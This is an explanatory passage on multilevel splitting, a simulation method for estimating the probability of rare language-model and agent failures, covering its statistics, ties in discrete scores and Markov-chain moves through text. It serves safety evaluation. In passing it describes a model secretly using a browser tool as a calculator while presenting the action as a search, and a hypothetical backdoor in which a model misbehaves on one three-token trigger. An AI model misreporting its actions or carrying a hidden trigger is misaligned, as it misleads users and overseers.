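# Multilevel splitting for rare behaviours of language models and agents

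## What is multilevel splitting, and what would it measure in a language model?

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of events so rare that ordinary repeated trials would almost never produce them. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones and puts most of its computing effort into trials that have already got partway to the event. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the method to 1950s heuristics for studying the transmission of particles and the shapes of polymer molecules. It was later used for queuing networks and insurance risk, often under the name subset simulation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to image classifiers, to estimate how often a small random change to an image causes an error. In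 2026 several groups tried methods from this family on large language models, where the rare event might be a response that helps with a crime, or a coding agent deleting its user's files.

### The cost of direct sampling

Direct sampling, the obvious way to estimate a rare event's probability, is to draw N independent cases from the original distribution and take the fraction that fall in the event. If the true probability is p, the variance of this estimate divided by p² is (1 − p)/(Np). The typical relative error is the square root of that quantity, which is very nearly 1/√(Np) for small p.

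The expected number of hits is Np, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits rather than the number of samples. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, which means 100 million samples for an event with a probability of one in a million. With one million samples, the expected number of hits is one, and there is a 37% chance of getting none. The estimate is then zero, and the investigator knows only that p is probably below three in a million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest on the order of a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. That would yield about ten hits and a relative error of roughly 32%, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude. Nearly all of those samples are ordinary cases that provide almost no information about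 the event.

### Splitting one small probability into several larger ones

Suppose that some function gives every case a score, a number that rises as the case comes closer to the event, and that the event consists of all cases whose score reaches a final threshold. Now place a series of lower thresholds, called levels, on the way up: L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, with Lₖ the final one. Let Aᵢ be the set of cases scoring at least Lᵢ. Each of these sets contains the next, and Aₖ is the rare event itself, so

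p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₂) × … × P(Aₖ | Aₖ₋₁).

This is an identity, so it holds for any choice of intermediate levels. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six levels, then p = 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But no single factor is hard to estimate with the right samples. For example, a thousand cases drawn from those above L₅ would contain about a hundred above L₆.

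Those thousand cases are hard to get, because only one case in 100,000 is above L₅. Splitting generates them from the few that survived the previous level. We usually don't know in advance where to put the levels, so the adaptive version of the algorithm sets them as it runs. It keeps a population of N cases, called particles, and works as follows.

1. Draw N particles independently from the original distribution and compute their scores.
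2. Set a level at a quantile of the scores, so that a chosen fraction α of the particles (the top tenth, say) lies at or above it. If that level would reach the final threshold, skip to step 6.
3. Drop the particles below the level.
4. Copy the survivors, picking at random with replacement, until there are N particles again.
5. Move the copies: make random changes to each one while keeping it above the level. Then compute the new scores and return to step 2.
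6. Multiply together one factor of α for every level passed, and multiply the result by the fraction of the last population that lies in the rare event.

The moves in step 5 have to spread the copies out until they resemble fresh draws from the part of the distribution above the level. Just after copying, a population of 1,000 may contain only 100 distinct particles, each about ten times over, and none scores higher than the best particle did before. The moves are usually Markov chain moves of the Metropolis–Hastings type. Each one proposes a random change to a particle and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the new particle is relative to the old one under the original distribution, with a correction if the proposal favours one direction over the other. If the change would take the particle below the level, it is rejected and the particle stays where it was. Particles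 that start with the right conditional distribution keep it under these moves.

If the event is impossible, the quantile will never reach the final threshold and the loop will never end, so Webb and colleagues added a stopping rule. The running product can only shrink, so they stop once it falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which in effect means "less than the minimum". When the event is possible and the run succeeds, the last population also contains examples of it, which an engineer may find as useful as the probability estimate.

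### What the method saves

Take the one-in-a-million event again, with six factors of 0.1 and 1,000 particles per level. A single factor α estimated from N independent particles has a relative variance of (1 − α)/(αN), here 0.9/100 = 0.009. If the factors are independent, their relative variances very nearly add, so for K levels the total is about

K(1 − α)/(αN) = 6 × 0.009 = 0.054.

The square root is 0.23, so the typical error is 23%. Splitting uses 6,000 particles in six populations of 1,000, while direct sampling would need about 18.5 million samples for the same error. To reduce the error to 10%, splitting would need 5,400 particles per level, or 32,400 in all, while direct sampling would need 100 million samples.

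Counting only particles somewhat understates the computation, because every proposed move produces a new candidate that also needs a score. With ten moves per particle after the first population, the 23% estimate takes about 51,000 scores. Direct sampling would still take about 360 times as many.

Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as events become rarer. When the probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, direct sampling needs a thousand times as many samples. Splitting needs three more levels, and with 1,000 particles at each level its error rises from 23% to about 28%. In *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, Bréhier (2015) shows that for a given number of levels and particles the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal, and that the relative variance approaches −log(p)/N as the number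 of levels increases. The relative variance therefore grows with the logarithm of the rarity, and the error with the square root of that logarithm. At one in a million the limit is 13.8/N, about a quarter of the 54/N that six levels give, though using many closely spaced levels takes longer to run.

All of these figures assume what Bréhier calls the idealized setting. In this setting, the score has a continuous distribution, so ties do not occur, and we can draw independent cases from above any level. The adaptive estimate is then also unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals p. Bréhier concedes that we can rarely draw independent cases in real applications, because the Markov chain moves only approximate independent draws.

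Cérou and Guyader analysed the method with actual moves, for particles that are vectors of real numbers. As the population grows, setting the levels adaptively loses no precision compared with the best levels fixed beforehand. But the actual variance is the idealised variance plus further terms, whose size depends on how well the moves make each particle independent of its starting point. If a thousand copies barely move, they carry little more information than the few ancestors they came from, and 23% would be far too low an estimate of the error.

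### Language models as probability distributions

A language model fits this framework more naturally than its everyday uses suggest. It generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt c and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them at random. The probability of a whole response x₁, x₂, …, x_T is therefore a product:

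p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a random process like those that statistical physicists study. They define a rare event as an unusual value of some quantity measured on the response. In their experiments, that quantity is the reading difficulty of a children's story or the story's probability. For safety work, it could be a harm rating from a second model, and the rare event would be any response rated above a threshold.

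Such events matter because popular models produce so many responses. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and OpenAI has since said that its products reach more than one billion users a week. At the 2025 volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Testing before release does not measure behaviours this rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a new model answers real conversations recorded with an older one, and graders count the misbehaviour. Even with about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, OpenAI does not expect this approach to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.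 At the 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day. A failure with a rate of one in ten million would occur 250 times a day, but a test of a million samples would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Three sources of randomness

"The probability that the model does X" is ambiguous because the prompt, the sampled tokens and, for an agent, the environment can all be random. Studies that look alike may therefore be estimating different probabilities.

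If the prompt is random, the investigator must first choose a distribution to draw it from. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ask how often an input from a given distribution makes a small model output a particular token whose probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, build an artificial distribution of prompts and estimate how often it produces extremely long or repetitive responses. The result depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures allow comparisons between models under common conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

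If the prompt is fixed and the tokens are random, we get a different probability, such as the fraction of responses that would be harmful if one person sent the same question a million times. Liu and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues both estimate probabilities of this kind. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate them. Its motivation is that current safety evaluations focus on which inputs produce harm and ignore how outputs vary for a single input.

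For a chatbot in ordinary use, both sources contribute, and the overall rate is the fixed-prompt probability averaged over all the prompts that people send. Two very different models can have the same overall rate. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, while the other always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. A precise enough test on a handful of fixed prompts would find the problem in the first model but almost certainly miss it in the second.

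When the model works as an agent, taking actions through tools over many steps, its behaviour also depends on the environment. A single run may depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, network responses and temporary faults, all of which OpenAI lists as obstacles to replaying agent runs faithfully. Differences between the test environment and the real one can cause large errors even outside long agent runs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind OpenAI's account, compared forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. It separated the error due to these differences, including those in the tools and sampling software, from the error due to a changed mix of conversations.

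Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2, a 21-fold error. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Making the estimate more precise without fixing the environment would therefore have left it wrong by an order of magnitude.

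Many experiments remove one of the three sources of randomness by having the model always pick its most likely token, which is known as greedy or argmax decoding. Each prompt then has exactly one response, provided that nothing else varies. The fixed-prompt probability is then either zero or one, and the only quantity left to measure is the share of prompts whose response falls in the event. Parulekar and Liu work in this setting, as do Eshra and colleagues. An agent's environment can still vary under greedy decoding, since the agent may receive a different search result or an unexpected error message and then act differently.

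Greedy decoding simplifies the estimation but can raise or lower the rate being estimated. In the two-model example, the model with the rare trigger keeps its rate of one in a million. The other model's rate drops to zero if its most likely response to each prompt is harmless, even though users who receive randomly sampled responses would still encounter harmful ones.

### Static splitting and splitting along generation

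The adaptive algorithm described earlier is a form of static splitting. Its particles are complete objects, such as prompts or responses, and copies are identical until a Markov chain move changes them. Eshra and colleagues apply it to prompts. They alter the random numbers used to construct a prompt, send the new prompt to the model, and keep the change only if the response is still extreme enough for the current level. The score can be a direct measurement of the finished response, such as its length. However, the model must generate a full response for every proposed move that yields a new prompt, and the method needs moves that explore the space of prompts well.

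The other form, splitting along generation, applies to processes that unfold over time. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) analyses a version for randomly moving particles. N particles start from the same point. The algorithm replaces each particle that reaches the first threshold with a fixed number of copies, which continue under the original dynamics, and repeats this at each later threshold. The copies need no Markov chain move to make them differ, because each continues randomly from their shared past.

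The estimate is the number of particles that reach the event, divided by the starting number and by all the copying factors. Suppose that 1,000 particles start and there are six thresholds, the last of which is the event. At each stage, one in ten particles reaches the next threshold, and each particle that reaches one of the first five is replaced by ten copies. About 100 particles reach the event, so the estimate is 100/(1,000 × 10⁵), or one in a million. Lagnoux and Lezaud prove that an estimate calculated this way is unbiased.

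In a language model, a prefix (the part of a response written so far) corresponds to a particle partway along its path. Liu and colleagues pause generation at checkpoints and have the original model write more continuations from the prefixes that look more likely to end in the event, and fewer from the others. They weight each prefix to keep the final estimate unbiased. This avoids the need for moves through text, but the score must now be computed on unfinished responses, in which the behaviour of interest may not have appeared yet.

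The choice between the two forms also depends on what is random. Static splitting can work over prompts whether or not the model samples its tokens at random, but if it does, a prompt's score is also random and needs separate treatment. Splitting along generation needs randomness after a prefix is copied, because with greedy decoding and a fixed environment every copy would continue in the same way.

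## Why might results for continuous inputs fail for text?

The best-documented results for splitting on neural networks come from systems whose inputs are lists of real numbers. Webb and colleagues tested image classifiers by adding uniform random noise, up to a maximum size, to every pixel, so the possible inputs filled a small box around the original image. They scored each noisy image by subtracting the network's output for the class it had assigned to the original image from its highest output for any other class. The score was negative while the classification stayed the same and reached zero when it changed.

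The algorithm moved each particle by taking between 100 and 2,000 random steps through the space of pixel values at every level. It halved a particle's step size when the particle's acceptance rate fell below 23.4% and increased it by 2% when the rate was higher.

On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, splitting with 10,000 particles matched direct sampling with five billion draws wherever errors were common enough for direct sampling to measure. Splitting took a few minutes per estimate, and direct sampling took about twenty. The photographs have about four times as many input values as the digits and needed more steps per level for comparable accuracy. A larger network, with about two million parameters, left room in memory for only 300 particles, but the estimates still agreed with direct sampling.

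Another test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties but none of the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Direct sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

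Webb and colleagues treated some of their estimates as zero only when they fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Direct sampling can check only the top of that range. To measure bias on the collision network, they used properties with probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. For much rarer events, the estimates settled down as the number of steps per level increased, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

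### What the image experiments relied on

Pixel values are real numbers, so a step can be as small as the algorithm needs. The output of an image network is also a continuous function of its input, so a small enough step changes the score by as little as we like. A particle strictly above the current level can therefore always move somewhere without falling below it, and if too many moves are rejected, halving the step size reliably fixes the problem.

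The score also changed gradually as an image approached misclassification. A noisy image whose margin had halved was closer to an error than one whose margin had not shrunk, so the survivors at each level were good starting points for reaching the next level.

Finally, Webb and colleagues knew the density of the inputs because they had chosen it. Every point in the box was equally likely and the random steps were symmetric, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule reduced to accepting a new point if it was inside the box and above the level.

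The product formula holds for any nested events, so it still holds for text. Text makes it harder to place the levels and to move particles between them.

The smallest change to a prompt is to replace, insert or delete one token, but even that may change the meaning greatly. For example, changing "with" to "without" can reverse a request. If the algorithm rejects most single-token changes, it cannot try smaller ones. Under greedy decoding, changing the prompt may leave the response identical, or it may alter an early token and make the rest of the response very different. A score computed from the response can therefore be the same for many prompts and then jump at the next one.

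The model gives the density of responses to a fixed prompt, but nobody has a formula for the density of what users type, which is one reason Eshra and colleagues built an artificial distribution.

Their construction also shows that a score can be discontinuous even when the starting point is continuous. It begins with 200 random real numbers, converts them into positions in a model's embedding space (where each token corresponds to a point), and rounds each position to the nearest token. All the settings of the 200 numbers that round to the same prompt produce the same response and the same score, so the score stays constant within each region of settings and jumps at the borders.

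### Ties in the score

Suppose that a judge rates responses on a short scale and that, out of 1,000 particles, 850 score 0 and 150 score 1. An algorithm meant to keep the top tenth sets the level at the hundredth-highest score, which is 1, and 150 particles qualify. The correct factor for this level is therefore 0.15. A program that records the intended 0.1 makes its estimate too low by a factor of 1.5, and four such levels make it too low by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five. Requiring a score above 1 does not help, because no particle would survive to be copied.

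The outcome can be worse when fewer particles score 1. If 950 score 0 and 50 score 1, the hundredth-highest score is 0, and a level of 0 excludes no particles. A program that still records 0.1 as the fraction that passed divides its estimate by ten without making any progress. Webb and colleagues' program records the actual fraction, here 1, so its estimate doesn't change. But the loop may then repeat indefinitely, and their stopping rule will not end it because the running product no longer shrinks.

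Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022), in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, produced both failures with a random variable that has only seven possible values. The event had a probability of one in 100,000, and the standard algorithm used 1,000 samples per level. When every step towards the event had a conditional probability of exactly 0.1, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was 97.8% too low. This happened because the hundredth-best sample is almost equally likely to fall in the next state or the current one, and whenever it falls in the current one, the algorithm multiplies its estimate by 0.1 without having moved closer to the event. When one step had a probability of about one in 600, the algorithm entered an endless loop.

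This problem also affects current work on language models. Eshra and colleagues record 0.1 for every completed level, and they acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that their program does not account for them. The bias is probably small when the score is the length of a response, since lengths vary widely, but it could be large when a judge scores responses on a five-point scale. Rejected moves also create ties, because copies that have not moved have identical scores.

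The simplest way to handle ties is to count every particle the algorithm removes. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, give the rule for random processes that advance in discrete steps. Their algorithm normally removes the single lowest-scoring particle at each iteration. If several particles tie for lowest, it removes all of them and multiplies the estimate by the fraction of particles that remains. They cite a theorem that this estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and almost any score, provided the algorithm stops after finitely many iterations.

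The theorem applies to splitting during generation, where copies continue under the original dynamics, but not to Markov chain moves that only approximate the right distribution. It also doesn't guarantee precision, because an unbiased estimator can return zero in nearly all runs and values far above the true probability in a few. If all particles tie for the lowest score, the population goes extinct and the run usually returns zero.

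*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that, when splitting removes one particle at a time, adding particles does not correct an estimate that ignores ties. This version of splitting multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N at each removal, where N is the number of particles. In one test, the true probability was 0.068, and about 60% of the simulated paths tied at their starting score. Walter's expressions for the number of removals imply that, as N grows, the uncorrected estimate would approach about 0.037 if a replacement may tie with the removed particle, and about 0.094 if it must score higher. His corrected estimators all averaged 0.068 over 10,000 runs.

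One of Walter's corrections breaks ties by giving each particle an independent random number between 0 and 1. This restores the relative variance to its value for a continuous score, about −log(p)/N. The correction needs no knowledge of the problem, so it would work unchanged with a judge's ratings of text. However, the random numbers carry no information about which of the tied prompts is closer to the event, so the algorithm still has to keep drawing until particles leave the plateau. If a fraction Δ of the cases at or above the tied score lies strictly above it, this takes 1/Δ − 1 extra draws per particle on average, which is nine when Δ is 0.1 and about 600 when Δ is 1/600.

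Chan and colleagues instead let the amount of sampling vary. When a tie would produce a level that excludes no particles, their algorithm places the level just above the tied score, extends the Markov chains until enough particles lie beyond it (50 in the seven-value example), and records the actual fraction beyond it. This reduced the average error from 97.8% to 3.5% in the first case. In the second, where the standard algorithm had looped, the average error was 2.4%. The second case took about 45,000 samples, compared with 6,000 for the first, because it has one rare step.

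This remedy also suits text, since it requires only a score and a way to extend the chains. But in another of their tests, the method performed only about as well as direct sampling in a setting where 99.9% of cases shared one score.

### Steps too rare to sample

A step between levels can be rare even if its probability is tracked accurately. For example, a model might misbehave only when its prompt begins with one particular sequence of three tokens. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and the prompt distribution draws each token uniformly and independently. The score is the number of trigger tokens in the right place, so it ranges from 0 to 3.

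| Step | Conditional probability | Samples for 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| To at least one match | 3/50,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 830,000 |
| From one match to two | 1/50,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 million |
| From two matches to three | 1/150,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 million |

The three factors multiply to 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, the correct answer, and the score is never misleading. But a population of 1,000 has only about a 6% chance of containing any particle with a match. Under Bréhier and Lelièvre's rule, the other 94% of runs would go extinct immediately. Chan and colleagues' rule would keep sampling until it had 50 survivors at each step, which would require scoring nearly 11 million prompts in total.

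That total is still far below the roughly 10¹⁵ prompts that direct sampling would need for similar precision. It might be practical for a small model that produces one token per prompt. A large model would have to write about eight times as many full responses as there were conversations in OpenAI's simulated deployments.

The particles also have trouble moving. If a particle has only the first trigger token in place and changes one token at a time, it cannot exchange that match for one in the second position, because losing the first match would drop it below the level. It must find another match before it can give up the first, and each attempt has a one in 50,000 chance of success. The survivors therefore keep their ancestor's match. This does no harm in this example because the three positions are interchangeable. If some partial matches were better starting points than others, a few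 lucky ancestors could determine the whole estimate.

An investigator would also need to know the trigger already to compute this score. Someone who sees only the model's responses might find nothing unusual until all three tokens were in place. The score would then be 0 for every other prompt, so splitting would have to reach the trigger in a single step with a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and would have no advantage over direct sampling. Webb and colleagues similarly warned that when an effective adversary chooses the input images, the failures may occupy a region so small that their method never finds it.

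An event of the same rarity can be easy to reach if the score rises in smaller steps. The chance that 47 fair coin flips match a given sequence is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, almost the same as for the trigger, and the two spaces are almost the same size. If the score is the number of matches, the hardest step is the last, from at least 46 matches to all 47, which has a conditional probability of 1/48. A few thousand particles could estimate that easily. Both examples are discrete and both scores count correct symbols, so the difference comes from the number of possible values per symbol, which is 2 for a coin and 50,000 for a token.

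### Evidence from counting problems

Researchers have used splitting for years on discrete problems like coin flipping. Reuven Rubinstein, and separately Zdravko Botev and Dirk Kroese, adapted it to count the solutions of combinatorial problems. Splitting estimates the probability that a random candidate is a solution, and multiplying that probability by the known total number of candidates gives an estimate of the number of solutions.

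*Counting with Combined Splitting and Capture-Recapture Methods* (Dupuis, Kaynar and colleagues, 2011) applied this idea to a logic problem with 122 true-or-false variables and 515 clauses. Each clause names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause requires. The score is the number of clauses that hold, and a solution satisfies all 515. Ten runs with 25,000 particles gave an average estimate of 1.44 million solutions among 5.3 × 10³⁶ candidates, a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³¹. The estimates typically varied by 18% between runs.

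Ties are common in this problem because the score is a whole number and thousands of particles share each value. Dupuis and colleagues kept every particle that tied at the level and recorded the fraction actually kept. In one run they report in detail, this fraction varied between 31% and 0.6% over 33 levels and was smallest at the last. They also tried problems with known answers. When they estimated how many graphs have a given number of links at each node, ten runs averaged 7,312, about 1% below the exact count of 7,392. For tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals, the average was also about 1% below the exact count of 2.2 × 10¹⁶.

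These results show that splitting can work without continuous inputs, but their success depends on features that text may lack. Hundreds of clauses each contribute a little to the score, so a candidate can improve by one clause at a time. The original distribution is uniform. The moves also take little computation. The Gibbs sampler that Dupuis and colleagues use visits each variable in turn and redraws it from the values that keep the particle at or above the level. Each variable has two possible values, so the sampler has only one alternative to check, which takes a little arithmetic.

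A token has tens of thousands of alternatives, and checking each one requires generating and scoring a response. Even trying a single replacement at each position would take 40 responses for one pass through a 40-token prompt, or 40,000 for a population of 1,000 such prompts at one level. If the prompt distribution is meant to resemble ordinary language, changing one token also changes the probability of the tokens around it. Researchers have proposed several kinds of moves that account for this.

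Another approach is to smooth the score. Frédéric Cérou, Arnaud Guyader, Rubinstein and Radislav Vaisman replaced the count of satisfied clauses with a continuous quantity, built so that its chance of passing the final threshold equals the probability of a solution. According to Walter, they found that this improved performance in practice. Walter then compared it with his own method on a problem with 75 variables and 325 clauses, for which Botev and Kroese had supplied a precise reference probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰. With similar numbers of samples, the smoothed version had a relative error of 33%, rather than the 12% that theory predicted, while the best of Walter's estimators for the original score had an error of about 18%.

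Walter attributes the shortfall to imperfect moves and concludes that smoothing can make it harder to sample above each level. His comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because his own method also kept every sample it generated as a possible starting point for later moves. But it shows that removing ties helps little if the particles then move badly.

Smoothing is also harder to design for text. Partial success on a logic problem can be measured by counting the satisfied clauses, but a request for help with a crime has no similar parts to count. A harm classifier that outputs a probability would provide a continuous score with few exact ties. But if its scores for harmless responses differ only by noise, ranking those responses is no better than breaking ties at random.

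Chan and colleagues propose another remedy, a sampler for problems with only discrete inputs. It draws new candidates from the original distribution, excludes any discarded at earlier levels, and accepts those above the current level. When there are few possible candidates, the discarded ones soon include most of those that would fail to clear the current level. In a test with 25 yes-or-no inputs, the sampler still accepted every proposal at the fourth level, but with 100 inputs it accepted only 0.2% at that level.

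There are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible prompts of 40 tokens. Unless the prompt distribution is concentrated on a few of them, leaving out a few thousand discarded prompts would hardly change it. The sampler would accept candidates about as rarely as direct sampling finds acceptable ones. Particles already partway to the event therefore need moves that keep most of their text.

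## How can a Markov chain move through text?

It is easy to change a response while keeping most of its text, for example by swapping a word or rewriting the ending. For splitting, the changes must also preserve the model's distribution restricted to responses above the current level. The Metropolis–Hastings rule ensures this for almost any way of proposing changes, but proposals differ greatly in how much compute they need and how quickly they make copied particles different from one another.

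### The acceptance rule above a level

Let p(x) be the probability that the model generates response x, s(x) the response's score and L the current level. The moves must preserve the distribution

π(x) = p(x) / P(s ≥ L) if s(x) ≥ L, and 0 otherwise.

From x, the chain proposes a new response x′ with probability q(x′ | x). If x′ scores below L, the chain rejects it. Otherwise the chain accepts it with probability

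min{1, [p(x′) q(x | x′)] / [p(x) q(x′ | x)]}.

π(x) and π(x′) both have the unknown P(s ≥ L) as a denominator, so it cancels in their ratio. We can therefore run the chain without knowing this probability, which splitting is meant to estimate.

The moves must also connect all the responses above the level, perhaps through many steps. Otherwise a chain could run forever without reaching some of them.

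*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to text that must obey a grammar, such as test scripts for a database program. This is in effect a single level with a yes-or-no score. In one example, only two of 500 ordinary responses from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model satisfied the grammar. A program can check a grammar token by token and block any token that would break it, so every proposal is valid. A harm rating usually can't be checked token by token, so splitting has to generate each new response before checking whether it clears the level.

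### Changing one token at a time

The Gibbs sampler from the counting problems can be adapted directly to text. The text version picks a position and redraws the token there from its exact conditional distribution, given all the other tokens and the level. It needs no rejection step because the draw already has the right distribution.

Computing the exact conditional is impractical for a language model. The model directly gives the probability of a token given the text before it, but the exact conditional also depends on how probable the later text is after that token. For every candidate token, the model must recompute the probability of the rest of the response, and the scorer must rate the result. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a single move would take 50,257 evaluations by the model and another 50,257 by the scorer.

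*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier samplers that consider only the k most likely tokens given the preceding text. This slightly changes the distribution, because the chain can replace a token outside the top k but cannot put it back. That could matter for rare events, which may depend on such unlikely tokens.

Even an exact sampler can get stuck if it replaces one token at a time. To change "New York" into "Los Angeles", it must pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and the model gives both a very low probability. Faria and colleagues argue that chains of this kind become trapped and rarely produce plausible text. One-token replacements also cannot change the response's length.

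A masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides, offers cheaper proposals. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes a 2022 sampler by Mireshghallah and colleagues that hides a random token and draws a replacement from such a model. Adapted to a splitting level, its acceptance probability for a new response above the level would be

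min{1, [p(x′) m(xᵢ | rest)] / [p(x) m(x′ᵢ | rest)]},

where m is the masked model's prediction for position i. Each move takes one pass through the masked model, one through the original model and one scoring. It requires the original model's probability for a complete text, which rules out services that return only the text itself.

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran their chains for more than eight passes over all positions, or over 800 proposals for a 100-token response. The "New York" problem also remains, because the masked model is given "York" and proposes words that go with it.

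### Using gradients to choose the token

Gibbs-with-gradients, a sampler from 2021, chooses token swaps without testing every one. It represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's place in the vocabulary, and computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to these lists. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap at each position would change the log-probability, and is more likely to propose swaps with higher estimates.

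The discrete Langevin proposal, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, can change many tokens at once. In the form that *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) gives, it proposes a valid text x′ with probability proportional to

exp(−‖x′ − x − ηg(x)‖² / 4η),

where g(x) is the gradient and η a step size. The expression favours texts near the point that a small step along the gradient would reach. It also splits into one factor per position, so the sampler can draw all the new tokens in parallel. Both samplers then apply the Metropolis–Hastings correction.

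Each proposal needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, because the correction depends on the gradient at the new text as well as the old. This requires access to the model's weights. Above the level, the gradient of log π equals the gradient of log p, so it points towards more probable text rather than higher-scoring text. A sampler could add the gradient of the score to its proposals, but only if the score has one, as is the case for a neural classifier that takes the same token representation as input but not for a word count.

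These chains get stuck because a gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is never a small change. When the gradient's estimates are poor, the correction rejects most proposals. Reducing η leaves nearly every token unchanged, and increasing it changes several tokens at once, often producing nonsense.

More recent work improves the samplers without removing this obstacle. *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling* (Zhou and Tan, 2025) adds momentum, so that successive moves tend to continue in the same direction. Its sampler never rejects a proposal when the log-probability is a linear function of the variables, but a language model's log-probability is far from linear. *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms* (2026) improves convergence for variables with two possible values and leaves variables with more values to future work. *Discrete-Diffusion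 Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (2026) uses a diffusion model over tokens to keep its parallel changes plausible.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin, 2026) applies the Langevin proposal to language models but drops the term that penalises distance from the current token. In the one-hot representation, any two different tokens are equally far apart, so that term affects only how often a token changes, not what replaces it. MHIS also uses gradients, in a Metropolis–Hastings chain that moves over the tokens of a prompt and supplies samples for importance sampling.

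### Regenerating everything after a cut

Language models are much better at continuing text than at repairing its middle. A different kind of move takes advantage of this by cutting the response at a random point, keeping what comes before, and having the original model write a new ending.

Suppose the current response x has n tokens, counting the marker that ends it. The chain chooses a cut position c uniformly from 1 to n, keeps the tokens before c and generates the rest, which gives a new response x′ with n′ tokens. The probability of choosing this cut and writing this ending is

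(1/n) × p(new ending | shared beginning).

The reverse move has to choose the same cut in x′ and write the old ending, which has probability

(1/n′) × p(old ending | shared beginning).

The two responses begin identically, so the ratio of their probabilities under the model depends only on their endings:

p(x′) / p(x) = p(new ending | shared beginning) / p(old ending | shared beginning).

Substituting these into the Metropolis–Hastings ratio cancels every model probability and leaves only n/n′. The chain therefore accepts a new response above the level with probability min{1, n/n′} and rejects any response below it. If all responses have the same length, it accepts every new response above the level.

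The length ratio corrects for a bias towards long responses. The chance of cutting at the tenth token is 1 in 50 for a 50-token response but only 1 in 100 for a 100-token response. Without the correction, the chain would move to longer responses too often and would over-represent each response in proportion to its length. With it, the chain accepts only half of the proposals that go from 50 tokens to 100. Faria and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues both derive this ratio, though for targets that favour high scores gradually instead of requiring a score above a fixed level.

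With a uniformly chosen cut point, each move regenerates about half of the response on average and requires one score for the new version. The chain doesn't use token probabilities, so it can run through a commercial interface that returns only text, provided that the interface lets the caller supply the beginning of the response.

The chain must sometimes cut the text before the first token, discarding everything. Dorman and colleagues point out that otherwise the chain can never change that token. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that their chains converge as long as the rule for choosing cuts sometimes discards the whole text.

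Another model can write the new endings, but then the probabilities no longer cancel. The chain has to multiply the acceptance ratio by

[p(new ending) / r(new ending)] × [r(old ending) / p(old ending)],

where r is the other model's probability and all four terms are conditional on the shared beginning. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smaller model to save computation, a model fine-tuned to produce the event, or the original model with a jailbreak prompt (one designed to get round its safety training). Such endings would clear the level more often. But each ratio is a product over every regenerated token, so even modest disagreements between the models can make acceptance very unlikely for a long ending.

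### Early and late cuts

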